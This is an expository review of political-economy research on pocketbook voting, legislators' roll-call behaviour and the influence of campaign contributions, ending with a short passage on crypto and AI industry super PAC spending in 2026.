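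A study of one tax cut can't show whether voters rewarded the policy itself or would have rewarded any extra money. *Is Pocketbook Voting Sensitive to Policy?*, a working paper from about 2025, makes this point and proposes a solution, which is to link a large survey panel to computer models of the tax and benefit system. The models are used to calculate how much of each person's income change came from policy, which is the g that Kramer said nobody could observe.

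### What lottery winners show

Lotteries hand out money at random, so among people who buy similar tickets, winnings are unrelated to earlier political views (in Kramer's terms, r is close to zero). Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green used this randomness in *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution* (2006), a survey of American lottery winners. Larger prizes made people more hostile to taxes on inheritances and slightly more hostile to redistribution, but had little effect on broader views about inequality or the government's role in social insurance. Self-interest showed up most clearly in views on inheritance taxes, which newly rich people have an obvious reason to dislike.

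Manuel Bagues and Berta Esteve-Volart studied the Spanish Christmas lottery in *Politicians' Luck of the Draw* (2016). Many people in one area often hold the same winning number, so a prize can make a whole province better off. The governing party gained votes in winning provinces, although it had done nothing to earn them. Bagues and Esteve-Volart suggest that happier voters may be more lenient, or may want things to stay as they are. Either explanation counts against the idea that pocketbook voters hold governments to account, and the result fits poorly with the Swedish finding that voters gave credit only to those who deserved it.

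### Large, clear stakes and the case that researchers undercount self-interest

Self-interest influences people most when a policy's effect on them is large, certain and easy to understand. In 1978 Californians voted for Proposition 13, which cut property taxes and limited future increases. David Sears had found little self-interest on other issues, but in *Tax Revolt* (1982) he and Jack Citrin found that homeowners were clearly more favourable to the measure than renters. In 1989 Donald Green and Ann Gerken found a similar split over cigarette taxes and smoking bans. Smokers were much more opposed than non-smokers, although the two groups held similar views on other subjects.

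These exceptions fit the theory of concentrated benefits and diffuse costs rather well, since a homeowner facing a tax bill of thousands of dollars, like a producer who wants an import limit, has a lot of money at stake. Even if most voters rarely think about their own finances, small groups may think about them a great deal when they stand to gain or lose a lot.

In *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* (2014), Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban argue that researchers have undercounted self-interest by defining it too narrowly and then removing much of it with statistical controls. In their view, people's interests include how they live and whom they compete with, as well as this year's income. For example, members of a minority have a stake in laws against discrimination, and people with casual sexual relationships have a stake in access to abortion.

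Invented figures can illustrate their point about controls. Suppose 70 per cent of poor people and 30 per cent of rich people call themselves liberals, and the rest call themselves conservatives. At both income levels, 75 per cent of liberals and 25 per cent of conservatives support a new benefit for the poor. Support is then 60 per cent among the poor and 40 per cent among the rich, a gap of 20 points. But if a researcher compares only liberals with liberals and conservatives with conservatives, the gap disappears, and income seems not to matter. If poor people became liberals because liberal policies help them, controlling for ideology has hidden a real effect of self-interest.

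Much of the argument depends on that "if". People also get their politics from parents, churches and neighbours, who often share their income and background. A correlation between a group and an opinion can't show whether its members are thinking of themselves, of the group, or of injustices they know more about. A wider definition of interest also makes it easier to find one that fits any opinion after the event, a fault Green and Shapiro found throughout rational choice research. Even in the invented example, 40 per cent of the poor oppose a benefit meant for them. Weeden and Kurzban give good reason to distrust estimates close to zero, but a moderate effect of self-interest falls far short of showing that the electorate votes for its own economic interest.

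### Inflation and the 2024 elections

Inflation after the pandemic revived the dispute. In exit polls for the 2024 US presidential election, nearly half of voters said their families were worse off than four years earlier, and roughly four in five of those voters chose Donald Trump. This looks like pocketbook voting, and a much stronger form of it than anything Kinder and Kiewiet found.

The figures may be biased in the same way as the raw Swedish answers, because someone who has decided to vote against the government has a reason to tell a pollster that times are hard. In the University of Michigan's long-running consumer survey, Republicans became more cheerful about the economy and Democrats gloomier soon after the election, before any policy had changed. Inflation is also close to Kramer's extreme case. Higher prices reach every household at once, so a survey that compares households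 will miss most of the harm they share. Governing parties lost support in many rich countries in 2024, which suggests that inflation hurt them. But those losses don't show whether voters were worried about their own bills or about the country, since either worry would have turned them against the government.

### Why unselfish voters can still produce bad laws

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that even if voters mostly want what is good for the country, the laws they support may not be good for it, because voters can be wrong about which laws would help.

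Caplan accepts the evidence that voters are not very selfish. His own evidence comes from a 1996 survey that asked the American public and economists the same questions about the economy. The public was much more worried about foreign trade, more suspicious of markets and profits, more inclined to see saving labour as a danger, and more pessimistic. To test whether economists' views differ because they are rich and secure, or because of their politics, Caplan estimated what economists would believe if they had ordinary incomes, jobs and ideologies. Most of the gap between them and the public remained.

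Optimists about democracy reply that voters' mistakes cancel out, but this happens only if the mistakes are random. Suppose a tenth of voters understand the import limit and oppose it, while the rest know nothing and split evenly. The limit then gets 45 per cent of the vote and fails, as it would if everyone were informed. But if the uninformed favour it 60 to 40 because they believe that imports destroy jobs, it gets 54 per cent and passes without any spending or capture by producers.

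Caplan thinks such beliefs persist because holding them does the believer almost no harm. A shopper who wrongly avoids a good product misses out on it, but a voter who is wrong about trade gets the same trade policy whatever they believe. Caplan adds that public spirit can make matters worse, because public-spirited voters who share a mistake will all support the same mistaken policy, whereas selfish voters with different interests would at least support different ones.

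His argument depends on economists being right, and some of the disagreement may be about values. A voter can know that a tariff raises prices and still want to protect a mining town, without being mistaken. The gap between the public and economists is better evidence of mistakes on questions of fact, such as whether trade has reduced total employment, than on questions about what a country should do.

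A different reply, from Quiggin's *Egoistic Rationality and Public Choice* (1987), is that voters don't need to understand economics because they can vote against the government whenever they are worse off than at the last election. Some will misjudge their interests, but on average this rule removes governments that harm the majority, and lobbyists can't manipulate it. Quiggin also doubts that voters are as ignorant as the theory of rational ignorance implies, since many of them pay for newspapers and take more interest in politics when more is at stake.

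Quiggin's rule applies much better to a large tax cut or a recession than to an import limit. A household whose income changes by thousands of dollars between elections will never notice the missing $10. Hundreds of small favours to organised groups could add up to a serious loss without any one of them affecting a vote. The Swedish evidence fits this pattern, because voters there responded to the government's most prominent economic policy, which had visibly changed their pay.

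What voters want, whether they are informed, and whether legislators respond to them are therefore separate questions. The import limit can pass because the public wrongly thinks it will help the country, because the public has never heard of it, or because legislators ignore a public that knows about it and objects. An organised group needs special influence only when legislators go against what their voters want, or would want if they knew the facts. Surveys of voters can't show how often that happens, because it depends on what legislators do.

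## Roll-call studies: do legislators follow ideology or constituents' interests?

In a roll-call vote, the legislature records how each member voted. The United States Congress has kept such records since 1789, so researchers can compare each vote with what the member's district stood to gain or lose. Economists call it "shirking" when legislators vote against their constituents' interests. If the economic theory of regulation is right, legislators should rarely shirk out of conviction.

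### How a roll-call regression works

A regression estimates how much each of several factors changes the chance of a yes vote when the other factors stay the same. For the import limit, a simple version would be:

chance of a yes vote = a + b·E + c·P + d·I

E is the percentage of the district's workers whom the producers employ. P is 1 if the member belongs to the party that favours the limit and 0 otherwise. I is the member's ideology, from −1 for a firm free-trader to 1 for a firm protectionist. Suppose a is 20 per cent, b is 4 points, c is 15 points and d is 30 points. In a district where the producers employ 5 per cent of workers, a member of the favouring party with an ideology score of 0 has a 20 + 20 + 15 = 55 per cent chance of voting yes. A firm protectionist from the same party and district has an 85 per cent chance, and a firm free-trader 25 per cent. If Stigler was right, d should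 be close to zero.

Early studies by economists left ideology out. In 1976 Jonathan Silberman and Garey Durden predicted votes on a minimum-wage bill from the numbers of union members, small-business owners, low-wage workers and teenage workers in each district. Members with more low-wage constituents were more likely to support the bill. Two years later James Kau and Paul Rubin added a measure of ideology and found that support rose with an area's average wage, which contradicted the earlier result. So the estimated effect of constituents' interests depended heavily on which other variables were included.

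Kau and Rubin's measure was the score that Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal pressure group, gives each member of Congress. Such groups typically base these scores on ten to thirty votes on issues they consider important (Poole 1981). A member who sided with the group on 16 of 20 votes would score 80.

### Strip mining in the Senate

The best-known study of this kind is Joseph Kalt and Mark Zupan's *Capture and Ideology in the Economic Theory of Politics* (1984). They examined Senate votes in 1977–78 on strip mining, or digging coal from the surface. Strip mining is cheap but ruins the land, and a new federal law would require mining companies to restore it. For each state, they measured what the rules would cost strip mines, the size of competing underground mines, and how much the state relied on coal for electricity. They also counted residents who hunted, fished or belonged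 to environmental groups.

Kalt and Zupan measured ideology using scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. These scores can reflect constituents' interests as well as a senator's beliefs, since a senator from a coal state may score low simply because many constituents work in mining. Kalt and Zupan therefore predicted each senator's score from the characteristics of the state, and took the prediction as the score constituents wanted. The residual, which is the gap between the actual and predicted scores, was their measure of the senator's own ideology. They then used the economic stakes, the predicted score and the residual together to explain the votes on strip mining.

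Suppose states with a certain mix of incomes and industries usually elect senators who score 40, but one such state has a senator who scores 65. The 25-point difference is that senator's residual. If senators with large positive residuals vote for strict mining rules more often than expected from their states' interests, ideology seems to be the reason.

The residual strongly predicted how senators voted. Kalt and Zupan concluded that senators use some of their freedom in office to promote "self-defined notions of the public interest", much as people spend spare income on things they enjoy. Economic stakes also mattered, but they could not explain the votes on their own. This was awkward for Stigler's theory, which is about rules like this one that impose costs on one industry and help its competitors.

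### Is the residual really ideology?

Peltzman (1984), in *Constituent Interest and Congressional Voting*, replied that "ideology" may stand for constituents' interests that researchers have measured badly. If the state in the example has many tourist businesses that depend on unspoiled hills, and their interests account for 15 of the senator's 25 points, only 10 are left for personal belief. Peltzman also argued against measuring the average resident, because a Democratic and a Republican senator from the same state win with different voters and each has reason to please their own. He therefore used the characteristics of the people who had voted for each senator. This reduced the effect of ideology but did not eliminate it, according to Bender and Lott's (1996) review of the research, *Legislator voting and shirking*.

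*Do legislators vote their constituents' wallets?* lists other factors that Kalt and Zupan left out, including the positions of interest groups and the executive branch, and a bill's chance of passing. Leaving out interest groups is a serious problem because a senator who does whatever a lobby asks, against constituents' interests, will have a large residual and appear to be voting on ideology. The method could therefore count behaviour that Stigler predicted as evidence against his theory.

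The residuals also have to average zero, whatever senators are like. Suppose three senators are 10, 20 and 30 points greener than their constituents want. The regression subtracts the average gap of 20 points, leaving residuals of −10, 0 and 10. The first senator then appears less green than constituents want, despite being 10 points greener.

John Jackson and John Kingdon raised the most damaging objection in 1992. An ideology score is a summary of votes, so using it to explain another vote is circular. If a mining union presses a senator on five of the twenty votes in the score and also on the strip-mining bill, the score will predict the vote on the bill even if the senator has no beliefs, because the union influenced both. Taking the residual does not help unless the researcher has measured the union's pressure and removed its effect. Jackson and Kingdon wrote that they had "no confidence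 that the residual represents members' ideologies". The scores also have faults as summaries of votes, and Brunell et al. (1999) found that relying on any single group's ratings is likely to distort the estimated effect of ideology.

These objections mean that the strip-mining study cannot tell us how much ideology mattered. It still shows that the economic stakes Kalt and Zupan could measure left a good deal unexplained. A defender of Stigler can always suggest another hidden interest, but the suggestion needs evidence of its own. (Adding ideology to the list of motives carries a similar risk, since a theory that allows every motive rules nothing out.)

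### Senators from one state and members about to retire

The economist Robert Higgs proposed counting how often a state's two senators vote on opposite sides, a test that needs no regression. Both senators represent the same people, so frequent disagreement is hard to explain by the interests of the state as a whole. Peltzman's point applies here too, since the two may serve different groups of supporters. But accepting that explanation means giving up the idea that a senator represents the state's typical voter.

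Another test uses members who are about to leave office. Voters can no longer punish them, so members who had been suppressing their beliefs should start voting according to them, and members willing to sell their votes should sell more freely. John Lott compared the voting of retiring and continuing members of the House between 1975–76 and 1977–78. In 199 of his 216 regressions, retirement made no significant difference. At the 5 per cent threshold, about 11 would appear significant by chance alone, so the 17 significant results are weak evidence of a change. Retiring members did, however, vote about 11 per cent less often.

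Bender and Lott conclude that elections are good at choosing people who already share their voters' aims, so members have no wish to change course before they leave. The literature Lott was reviewing included a good deal of his own work. They acknowledge that members may instead have ignored their voters all along, but they think this would require almost no competition in elections. One exception they report is a 1982 bill on how much of a car's content had to be American, on which members who were leaving Congress voted differently from those who were staying. The bill was protectionist, much like the import limit, so re-election may matter more for such bills than overall voting records suggest.

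### How well one dimension predicts votes

The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal mapped the votes without first defining ideology. Their method places every member on a line, usually read as running from left to right, and finds a dividing point for each roll call. Members on one side of the point are predicted to vote yes and those on the other side no. A computer adjusts the positions and dividing points until they predict as many votes correctly as possible.

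Over most of the history of Congress, legislators' positions on a single line correctly predict more than 80 per cent of their individual votes. A second dimension adds a few percentage points, and was most useful when slavery or civil rights divided the parties internally. Because many votes are lopsided, these figures should be compared with the accuracy of simply guessing that everyone voted with the majority. If senators split 65 to 35, that guess is right for 65 of them. A model that predicts 83 votes correctly eliminates 18 of the 35 errors, or about half.

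This much order would be surprising if members sold each vote separately, because the coalition behind a farm bill should then have little to do with the coalition behind a banking bill. But the line is itself built from votes, so Jackson and Kingdon's warning applies. The order might come from personal beliefs, party discipline, or districts whose interests align in the same way on many issues.

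The line doesn't explain everything, either. *Linear Probability Models of the Demand for Attributes* used a different statistical method and found that congressional votes have more dimensions than Poole and Rosenthal estimated, and that features of particular issues matter a good deal. A member can therefore be a reliable conservative on most votes and still make an exception on the import limit for the factory at home. Douglas Nelson and Eugene Silberberg found a similar pattern in defence votes, where ideology predicted senators' choices better on general spending than on particular projects. Bender and Lott object that a broad score would naturally predict broad votes better. A liberal senator from Washington state might want to cut the defence budget and still work to win contracts for Boeing.

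### Do voters sway legislators or select them?

Levitt (1996), in *How Do Senators Vote?*, followed senators over time to separate their beliefs from the pressures on them. He treated each senator's ideology as fixed and estimated how far votes moved when the state's preferences or the party's position changed. Senators' own ideology had the most influence on their votes, and the party line had some. Voters' wishes received only about a quarter of the weight, so if a state's voters moved 20 points to the left on a 100-point scale, the same senator would move only five points.

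Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, used close elections to study the House from 1946 to 1995. If candidates adapt to voters, stronger Democratic support in a district should let the Democrat vote further left in office and force the Republican to move left as well. If candidates follow their own views once elected, the extra support changes only who wins.

To test this, the researchers needed districts where chance had made one party stronger. They compared districts that a Democrat had barely won with districts that a Democrat had barely lost. The two groups were alike in income, race, location and every other characteristic the researchers checked. But in the next election, Democrats had the advantages of incumbency in the first group and Republicans had them in the second.

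After that next election, the representatives from the first group of districts had ADA scores about 21 points higher. Lee and colleagues then worked out how much of this gap came from a change in who won. Holding the seat raised the Democrats' chance of winning again by 48 percentage points, and Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans from similar districts:

0.48 × 47.6 ≈ 23

The change in winners therefore accounts for the whole 21-point gap. The remainder, about −2 points, is the estimate of how far electoral pressure swayed the members themselves, and it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Button repeated the analysis in 2017 with stricter methods and got the same answer. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this as a success in its entry *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*

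This is much better evidence than the strip-mining residuals, because it doesn't require measuring legislators' beliefs. But it is weaker evidence about representation than it may seem, because voters still choose between two candidates, and primaries may already have picked candidates who suit each party's supporters. Lee and colleagues also measured members' whole voting records, and a score based on twenty votes would hardly change if a member switched sides on one bill vital to the district.

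### Party pressure

Members of a party may vote together because they agree or because their leaders make them. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart (2001), in *The Effects of Party and Preferences on Congressional Roll Call Voting*, used candidates' answers to a policy survey to measure their views. This avoids most of the circularity of inferring legislators' views from the votes those views are meant to explain, although candidates may still give the answers their party or voters want to hear. Personal views had the larger effect on votes, but party also mattered, especially when votes were close.

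James Snyder and Tim Groseclose devised another test in 2000. Party leaders have little reason to pressure members when a bill is sure to pass by 90 votes to 10, so lopsided votes should reveal what members believe. Researchers can score members on those votes and then look at the close ones. If Democrats and Republicans with the same score split along party lines on close votes, party pressure is a likely cause. Lopsided votes mostly separate the extremes from everybody else, though, so they give only a rough idea of where moderates stand.

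Matsusaka (2025) compared 4,192 roll-call votes with the results of referendums on the same questions. The referendum results show directly what the majority in each district wanted, so he didn't have to infer it from incomes or occupations. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. When they voted against the majority, they mostly followed their own ideology. Matsusaka found some signs of party pressure, but they depended on how he ran the test and explained little of the voting.

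Matsusaka also tested whether fear of losing their seats made legislators follow the majority. They were no more likely to do so in competitive districts, when they could run again, or when the media were paying attention. This is hard to reconcile with Bender and Lott's claim that legislators nearly always represent their constituents. Bender and Lott inferred agreement largely from members' votes staying the same over time, whereas Matsusaka could observe what constituents wanted. On his evidence, members near retirement keep voting the same way partly because some had been following their own views all along. Questions that reach a referendum may be unusually contentious, though, so legislators could agree with constituents more often on routine business.

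### The votes on the 2008 rescue laws

The influence of constituents and donors was much more visible during the financial crisis of 2008. Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi studied House votes on two laws in *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis* (2010). The first, passed in July, offered government insurance on new mortgages for struggling homeowners. Almost every Democrat supported it and most Republicans opposed it. The second set aside $700 billion to rescue the banks. The House rejected it by 228 votes to 205 at the end of September, and passed an amended version by 263 to 171 four days later.

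Representatives were more likely to support the mortgage law if defaults had risen sharply in their districts, especially if the seat was competitive. They also responded more to defaults among voters of their own party, which fits Peltzman's view that legislators look after their supporters rather than the average resident. Representatives who had received more money from the financial industry were more likely to vote for the bank rescue. That correlation alone doesn't show that the money changed their votes, because donors may give to people who already agree with them.

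Ideology mattered here as well, since conservative representatives responded less than others to both defaults and financial-industry money. These results can be consistent with those of Lee and colleagues, because members may follow their beliefs on most bills and depart from them when the stakes at home are large and obvious. Such stakes include a wave of foreclosures and the import limit in a district where the producers are the main employer, but not a $10 cost per household.

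### Why sincere legislators may still fail the public

These studies count against the idea that legislators sell their votes to the highest bidder. If they did, their voting records would change as the bidders changed, and again before retirement, their last chance to sell. Most members of Congress vote stably and predictably, and seem to vote much the same whether their seats are safe or in danger. This is a problem for the strong version of public choice theory, but nothing in the 2008 votes contradicts the weak version, in which organised groups have an advantage on some issues.

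But a legislator who votes from conviction may hold views the public does not share. In Matsusaka's data, legislators cast about 1,400 votes against the majority in their own districts. Voters choose between packages of policies, so someone who likes a candidate's position on taxes and abortion may have to accept a position on imports they dislike. Legislators can also be sincerely wrong about what a law will do, as Caplan argued about voters.

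*Economic Inequality and Political Representation* (Bartels 2005) compared senators' votes with the opinions of rich, middle-income and poor people in their states. On the minimum wage, civil rights, government spending and abortion, senators appeared to respond considerably more to the affluent than to the middle class. The opinions of the poorest third had no apparent statistical effect on senators' votes. Senators may simply share the outlook of the affluent people they come from and mix with, so bribery is not needed to explain these results.

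Organised groups can also benefit from sincere legislators. If representatives rarely change their minds, a group gains more by influencing who wins the seat than by trying to persuade the winner. The thousand producers could spend their $10 million helping to elect committed protectionists, who would then vote for the import limit because they believe in it.

Roll calls also cover only the proposals that reach a recorded vote. If the import limit is one paragraph in a thousand-page trade bill, members vote on the bill as a whole, and the record doesn't show who asked for the paragraph. When a committee quietly drops a reform, there is no roll call. The theories expect organised groups to do best at winning narrow favours like these, so voting records probably understate their influence.

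## Campaign contributions: do they change votes or open doors?

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaign spending was about $200 million, while federal spending and regulation were worth hundreds of billions of dollars to their beneficiaries. If policy was for sale, the price was very low, and rival buyers should have bid it up.

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found the same puzzle three decades later. Defence firms and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, and the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts:

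$134 billion ÷ $13.2 million ≈ 10,000

Firms gave about $1 in contributions for every $10,000 they received in contracts. This ratio overstates their return, because firms keep only the profit and would have won many of the contracts anyway. But even if profits were 10 per cent of the contracts' value and only a tenth of those profits depended on politics, each dollar contributed would have earned about $100.

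The sugar industry seems to have earned an even higher return. Thomas Stratmann estimated in 1991 that $3,000 from sugar donors made a legislator almost certain to vote their way. He calculated that without the industry's money, the sugar subsidy would have narrowly lost the 1985 vote, which it won by 267 to 146. The industry gave $192,000, and the programme was worth more than $5 billion to it over five years.

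If returns were that high, every large company should have been giving as much as it could. Companies give mainly through political action committees (PACs), which pool donations from their managers. Yet 40 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC, and only 4 per cent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came near the legal limit of $10,000. Companies could have been passing up enormous profits, but Ansolabehere and colleagues thought it more likely that contributions bought much less than these ratios suggest.

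### Who gives, and why

Candidates and parties raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, of which individuals gave about $2.4 billion. Some 21 million people gave an average of $115 each, which is too little to buy a favour. Candidates in close races, who needed more money, also relied more on individuals. Individuals provided 60 per cent of the money and PACs 31 per cent in House races decided by fewer than five percentage points, compared with 48 and 46 per cent in races decided by at least 30 points. Politicians who can raise more money from ordinary supporters have less reason to give way to a lobby.

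Ansolabehere and colleagues see most campaign giving as participation, more like donating to a charity than buying shares. People give because they care about the cause, enjoy the contest or were asked by a friend. If this is right, total giving should rise with people's incomes, whereas if contributions are investments, it should rise with the size of government, because there is more to buy.

National figures cannot separate the effect of income on campaign spending from the effect of government size, because incomes and government grew together. The researchers therefore studied elections for state governor between 1976 and 2000, following each state over time. Campaign spending rose roughly in proportion to personal income. Once they allowed for income, the size of the state's budget made no detectable difference. Corporate executives also gave much like everyone else. A sample of 94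 top executives gave about 0.05 per cent of their pay to politics, close to the 0.04 per cent of national income spent on campaigns as a whole.

This is good evidence about total contributions, but a small part could still be investment. Business PACs give more to committee chairs and likely winners, while people who support a cause don't usually give this way. Ansolabehere and colleagues accept that these donors act like investors, and suggest that they may receive small benefits for their small contributions. Another possibility is that contributions buy a chance to make a case to legislators, which would make sense for groups that spent about ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions.

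### Do votes follow the money?

Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed nearly 40 articles on PAC contributions and votes in Congress. Most used regressions to test whether contributions predicted roll-call votes, controlling for factors such as party and ideology. In three out of four instances, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's side.

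The published table gives usable counts for 34 studies, which contain 472 estimates. Of these, 124 (26 per cent) were significant in the direction expected if contributions buy votes. The 2002 working-paper version describes this as one in four studies supporting that idea, but the fraction refers to individual estimates. Thirty of the 34 studies had at least one such estimate, and in 18 of them at least half the estimates were significant. One study with very weak results supplied 100 of the 472 estimates, which lowers the overall share.

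Chance alone would produce only about 12 significant estimates in the expected direction, so it does not fully explain the results. Stratmann pooled results from this literature in a 2005 review and rejected the hypothesis that contributions have no effect on votes. But the studies share a bias that pooling does not remove, because groups often give to legislators who already agree with them.

To reduce this bias, Ansolabehere and colleagues used the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gives House members for voting its way. They first compared different members between 1978 and 1994, allowing for party and for how each district usually voted. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score about 2 points higher, and an extra $50,000 from labour PACs with one about 6 points lower. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30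 points.

Like Levitt, they then followed the same members over time, to separate the effect of money from that of lasting beliefs. Suppose one member receives $100,000 from business and scores 80, while another receives $40,000 and scores 50. The gap could come from the money or from the members' beliefs. If the first member receives $160,000 two years later and still scores 80, the extra money has not raised the score, and beliefs probably explain the original gap. In this comparison, the effect of the extra corporate money shrank to about a tenth of a point and that of the labour money to less than one point, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

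Other studies that compared the same legislators' votes over time reached conflicting results. As *The Jeffords Effect* explains, Stephen Bronars and John Lott found no change in how legislators voted in their last term, when they no longer needed their donors. Stratmann compared two votes on financial regulation and found that legislators tended to support the industry more when it gave them more money. Because he matched one industry's contributions to votes that industry cared about, he could detect an effect that disappears in a score covering many kinds of bill. However, he studied only two votes, which is limited evidence for a general conclusion.

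Comparing the same member's votes at different times can also miss the influence of donations. If steady donations keep a member friendly to an industry for 20 years, neither the money nor the votes change, so the comparison shows no effect.

### Influence that recorded votes do not show

Donors may get more for their money in committee, where much of the work never reaches a recorded vote. In 1990, Richard Hall and Frank Wayman studied three House committees and found that contributions were associated with harder work by members who already agreed with the donors. Companies seem to value this kind of help. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, cite research showing that companies tend to give less to legislators who lose their seats on the committees that regulate them.

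A threat to spend money can also work without anyone spending it. If the producers who want the import limit promise to spend $10 million against any senator who opposes it, and 20 wavering senators give in, the producers keep their money and a researcher finds 20 favourable votes with no contributions behind them. Kalla and Broockman compare measuring influence by money spent to police judging how much guns matter in robberies by counting only the robberies in which someone fired.

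The point is sound, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a hidden threat could explain almost any vote. A fair test has to compare how politicians behaved before and after the threat became possible or stopped being credible.

### An experiment on access

Kalla and Broockman tested whether contributions help donors get access to legislators in an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning group, in the summer of 2013. The group wanted representatives to co-sponsor a bill banning a chemical, and it asked 191 congressional offices to each meet about a dozen of its local members. All of these members had given money to political campaigns. The group described them as "active political donors" in emails to 64 randomly chosen offices and as "concerned constituents" in emails to the other 127.

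| Most senior person who agreed to meet the group | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official, including the two above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The label had little effect on whether the group got a meeting, but a large effect on whom it met. Because the offices were assigned at random, the donors' existing friendships with legislators cannot explain the gap. The numbers are small (8 of 64 offices against 3 of 127 in the second row), but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The result for members of Congress alone is less certain.

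The emails did not say that anyone had given to the legislator, or how much. A large donor who knows the legislator personally might therefore do better than these groups did. But the staff may have taken the mention of donors as a sign that the group was serious about the bill. All the offices also belonged to one party, and the group making the request was trying to appeal to its own side.

The experiment shows very little about whether access changes policy. Only nine of the legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, with the same share in each group, and Congress never voted on it. Still, legislators have limited time, and meeting with donors leaves less of it for other people. If legislators hear mostly from donors, they can sincerely come to share the donors' views.

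### What firms gain when their candidates win

If contributions buy valuable favours, a company should be worth more when the candidate it backed wins. Cooper, Gulen and Ovtchinnikov (2009), in *Corporate Political Contributions and Stock Returns*, found that firms supporting more candidates later earned higher returns. But well-run firms may be better at choosing winners, or have more money to give.

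Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch (2020) avoided this problem by studying very close elections, as Lee and colleagues had done for voting records. They compared the share prices of firms that had donated to narrow winners with those of firms that had donated to narrow losers. Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) describes an early version of the study, which covered 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010. The estimated gain in a firm's value from a narrow victory averaged 0.05 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

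In their summary for the Cato Institute, the three researchers say they can rule out an average gain of more than 0.3 per cent, or $3 million for a company worth $1 billion. The median firm in the study was about this size and gave only $3,750 per election cycle, so even the statistically insignificant gain of 0.05 per cent, worth $500,000, would repay its contributions more than a hundred times over. The study is strong evidence that one more friendly politician seldom greatly improves a firm's prospects. But it cannot show that contributions are a bad investment, since firms may be getting small benefits for small contributions.

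Studies of close races also leave out many powerful politicians, such as committee chairs in safe seats. Fowler and his colleagues partly addressed this by using betting odds from 119 Senate campaigns. When a candidate's chances changed, the share prices of the firms that had backed that candidate did not move in any consistent way.

In *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, Akey (2015) studied close special elections to Congress and found that firms that had backed the winners earned returns 3 per cent higher than firms that had backed the losers. Links to members of powerful committees were especially valuable. The 3 per cent difference is ten times the largest average effect that Fowler and his colleagues considered possible. Their study covers many more elections, which is a reason to trust it more as a guide to the average, but a few connections could still be valuable even if the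 average is near zero.

The signs of such connections are clearer in local government, perhaps because local officials make more decisions about individual firms. *Returns to Political Contribution in Housing Markets* (Yu, 2020), a preliminary study, found that giving about $1,000 to an American mayor who narrowly won increased a developer's sales of new buildings by 12 per cent. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) found that Brazilian firms linked to the winners of close mayoral races became more likely to get public contracts. The links included supplying a campaign and belonging to an allied party, as well as donating. Public choice theory expects organised interests to win narrow favours such as building permits and contracts.

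### State policy after *Citizens United*

In January 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* that government could not limit what companies and unions spent on elections independently of the candidates. Twenty-three states had to drop their bans on such spending by companies, or by companies and unions. Researchers could compare these states with the rest, which had no such bans.

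*Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021) estimated what would have happened in each affected state without the ruling. It compared each one with a weighted average of unaffected states that had closely matched its policies before 2010, and measured how far the two later diverged. By 2016, the affected states had cut their top corporate tax rates by about 4 per cent relative to the comparison. In the eight states that had banned spending by companies but not unions, the cut was about 8 per cent. Laws on lawsuits also became more favourable to business, for example by limiting damages.

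These figures are percentages of the tax rate, so a 4 per cent cut lowers an average rate of about 7 per cent to roughly 6.7 per cent. The change is modest, but it applies to every profitable company in the state.

The researchers found no significant change in laws on abortion, guns or the compulsory purchase of property, in which companies as a whole have little at stake. Other studies had found that the ruling helped Republicans win seats in state legislatures, but if a general move to the right explained all the results, abortion and gun laws should have changed too. The estimate for abortion laws did lean conservative, but it was too uncertain to be good evidence of a shift. Gilens and colleagues suggest that companies' freedom to spend more when they feel threatened may matter more than the sums they spend. Their results fit that idea, but could also come from the election of legislators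 who were already friendlier to business.

Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson studied the same ruling in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (2022) and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared changes in affected and unaffected states over the ten years after 2010 and found no detectable effect on tax rates, tax revenue or special tax breaks for particular firms. They argue that the true effect is probably zero, and that their method is more robust than the weighted averages and leaves less room for the researcher's judgement.

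The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions. For most tax rates, Slattery and colleagues could rule out only changes larger than 10 to 20 per cent, so they would have missed a 4 per cent cut. Their summary for the Cato Institute makes the more defensible claim that independent corporate spending is unlikely to drive tax policy *substantially*. Both studies are evidence against the fear that companies would simply buy the laws they wanted once the limits were removed. But spending may still have a small effect on taxes, and companies may have had other ways of influencing state governments all along.

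### Cryptocurrency and AI money in the 2026 elections

The 2003 picture of politics funded by small donors predates super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. In 2000, PACs spent about $20 million independently of campaigns. Super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent $250 million in the 2026 congressional elections, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Crypto groups spent $170.5 million of this, up from $130 million in 2024.

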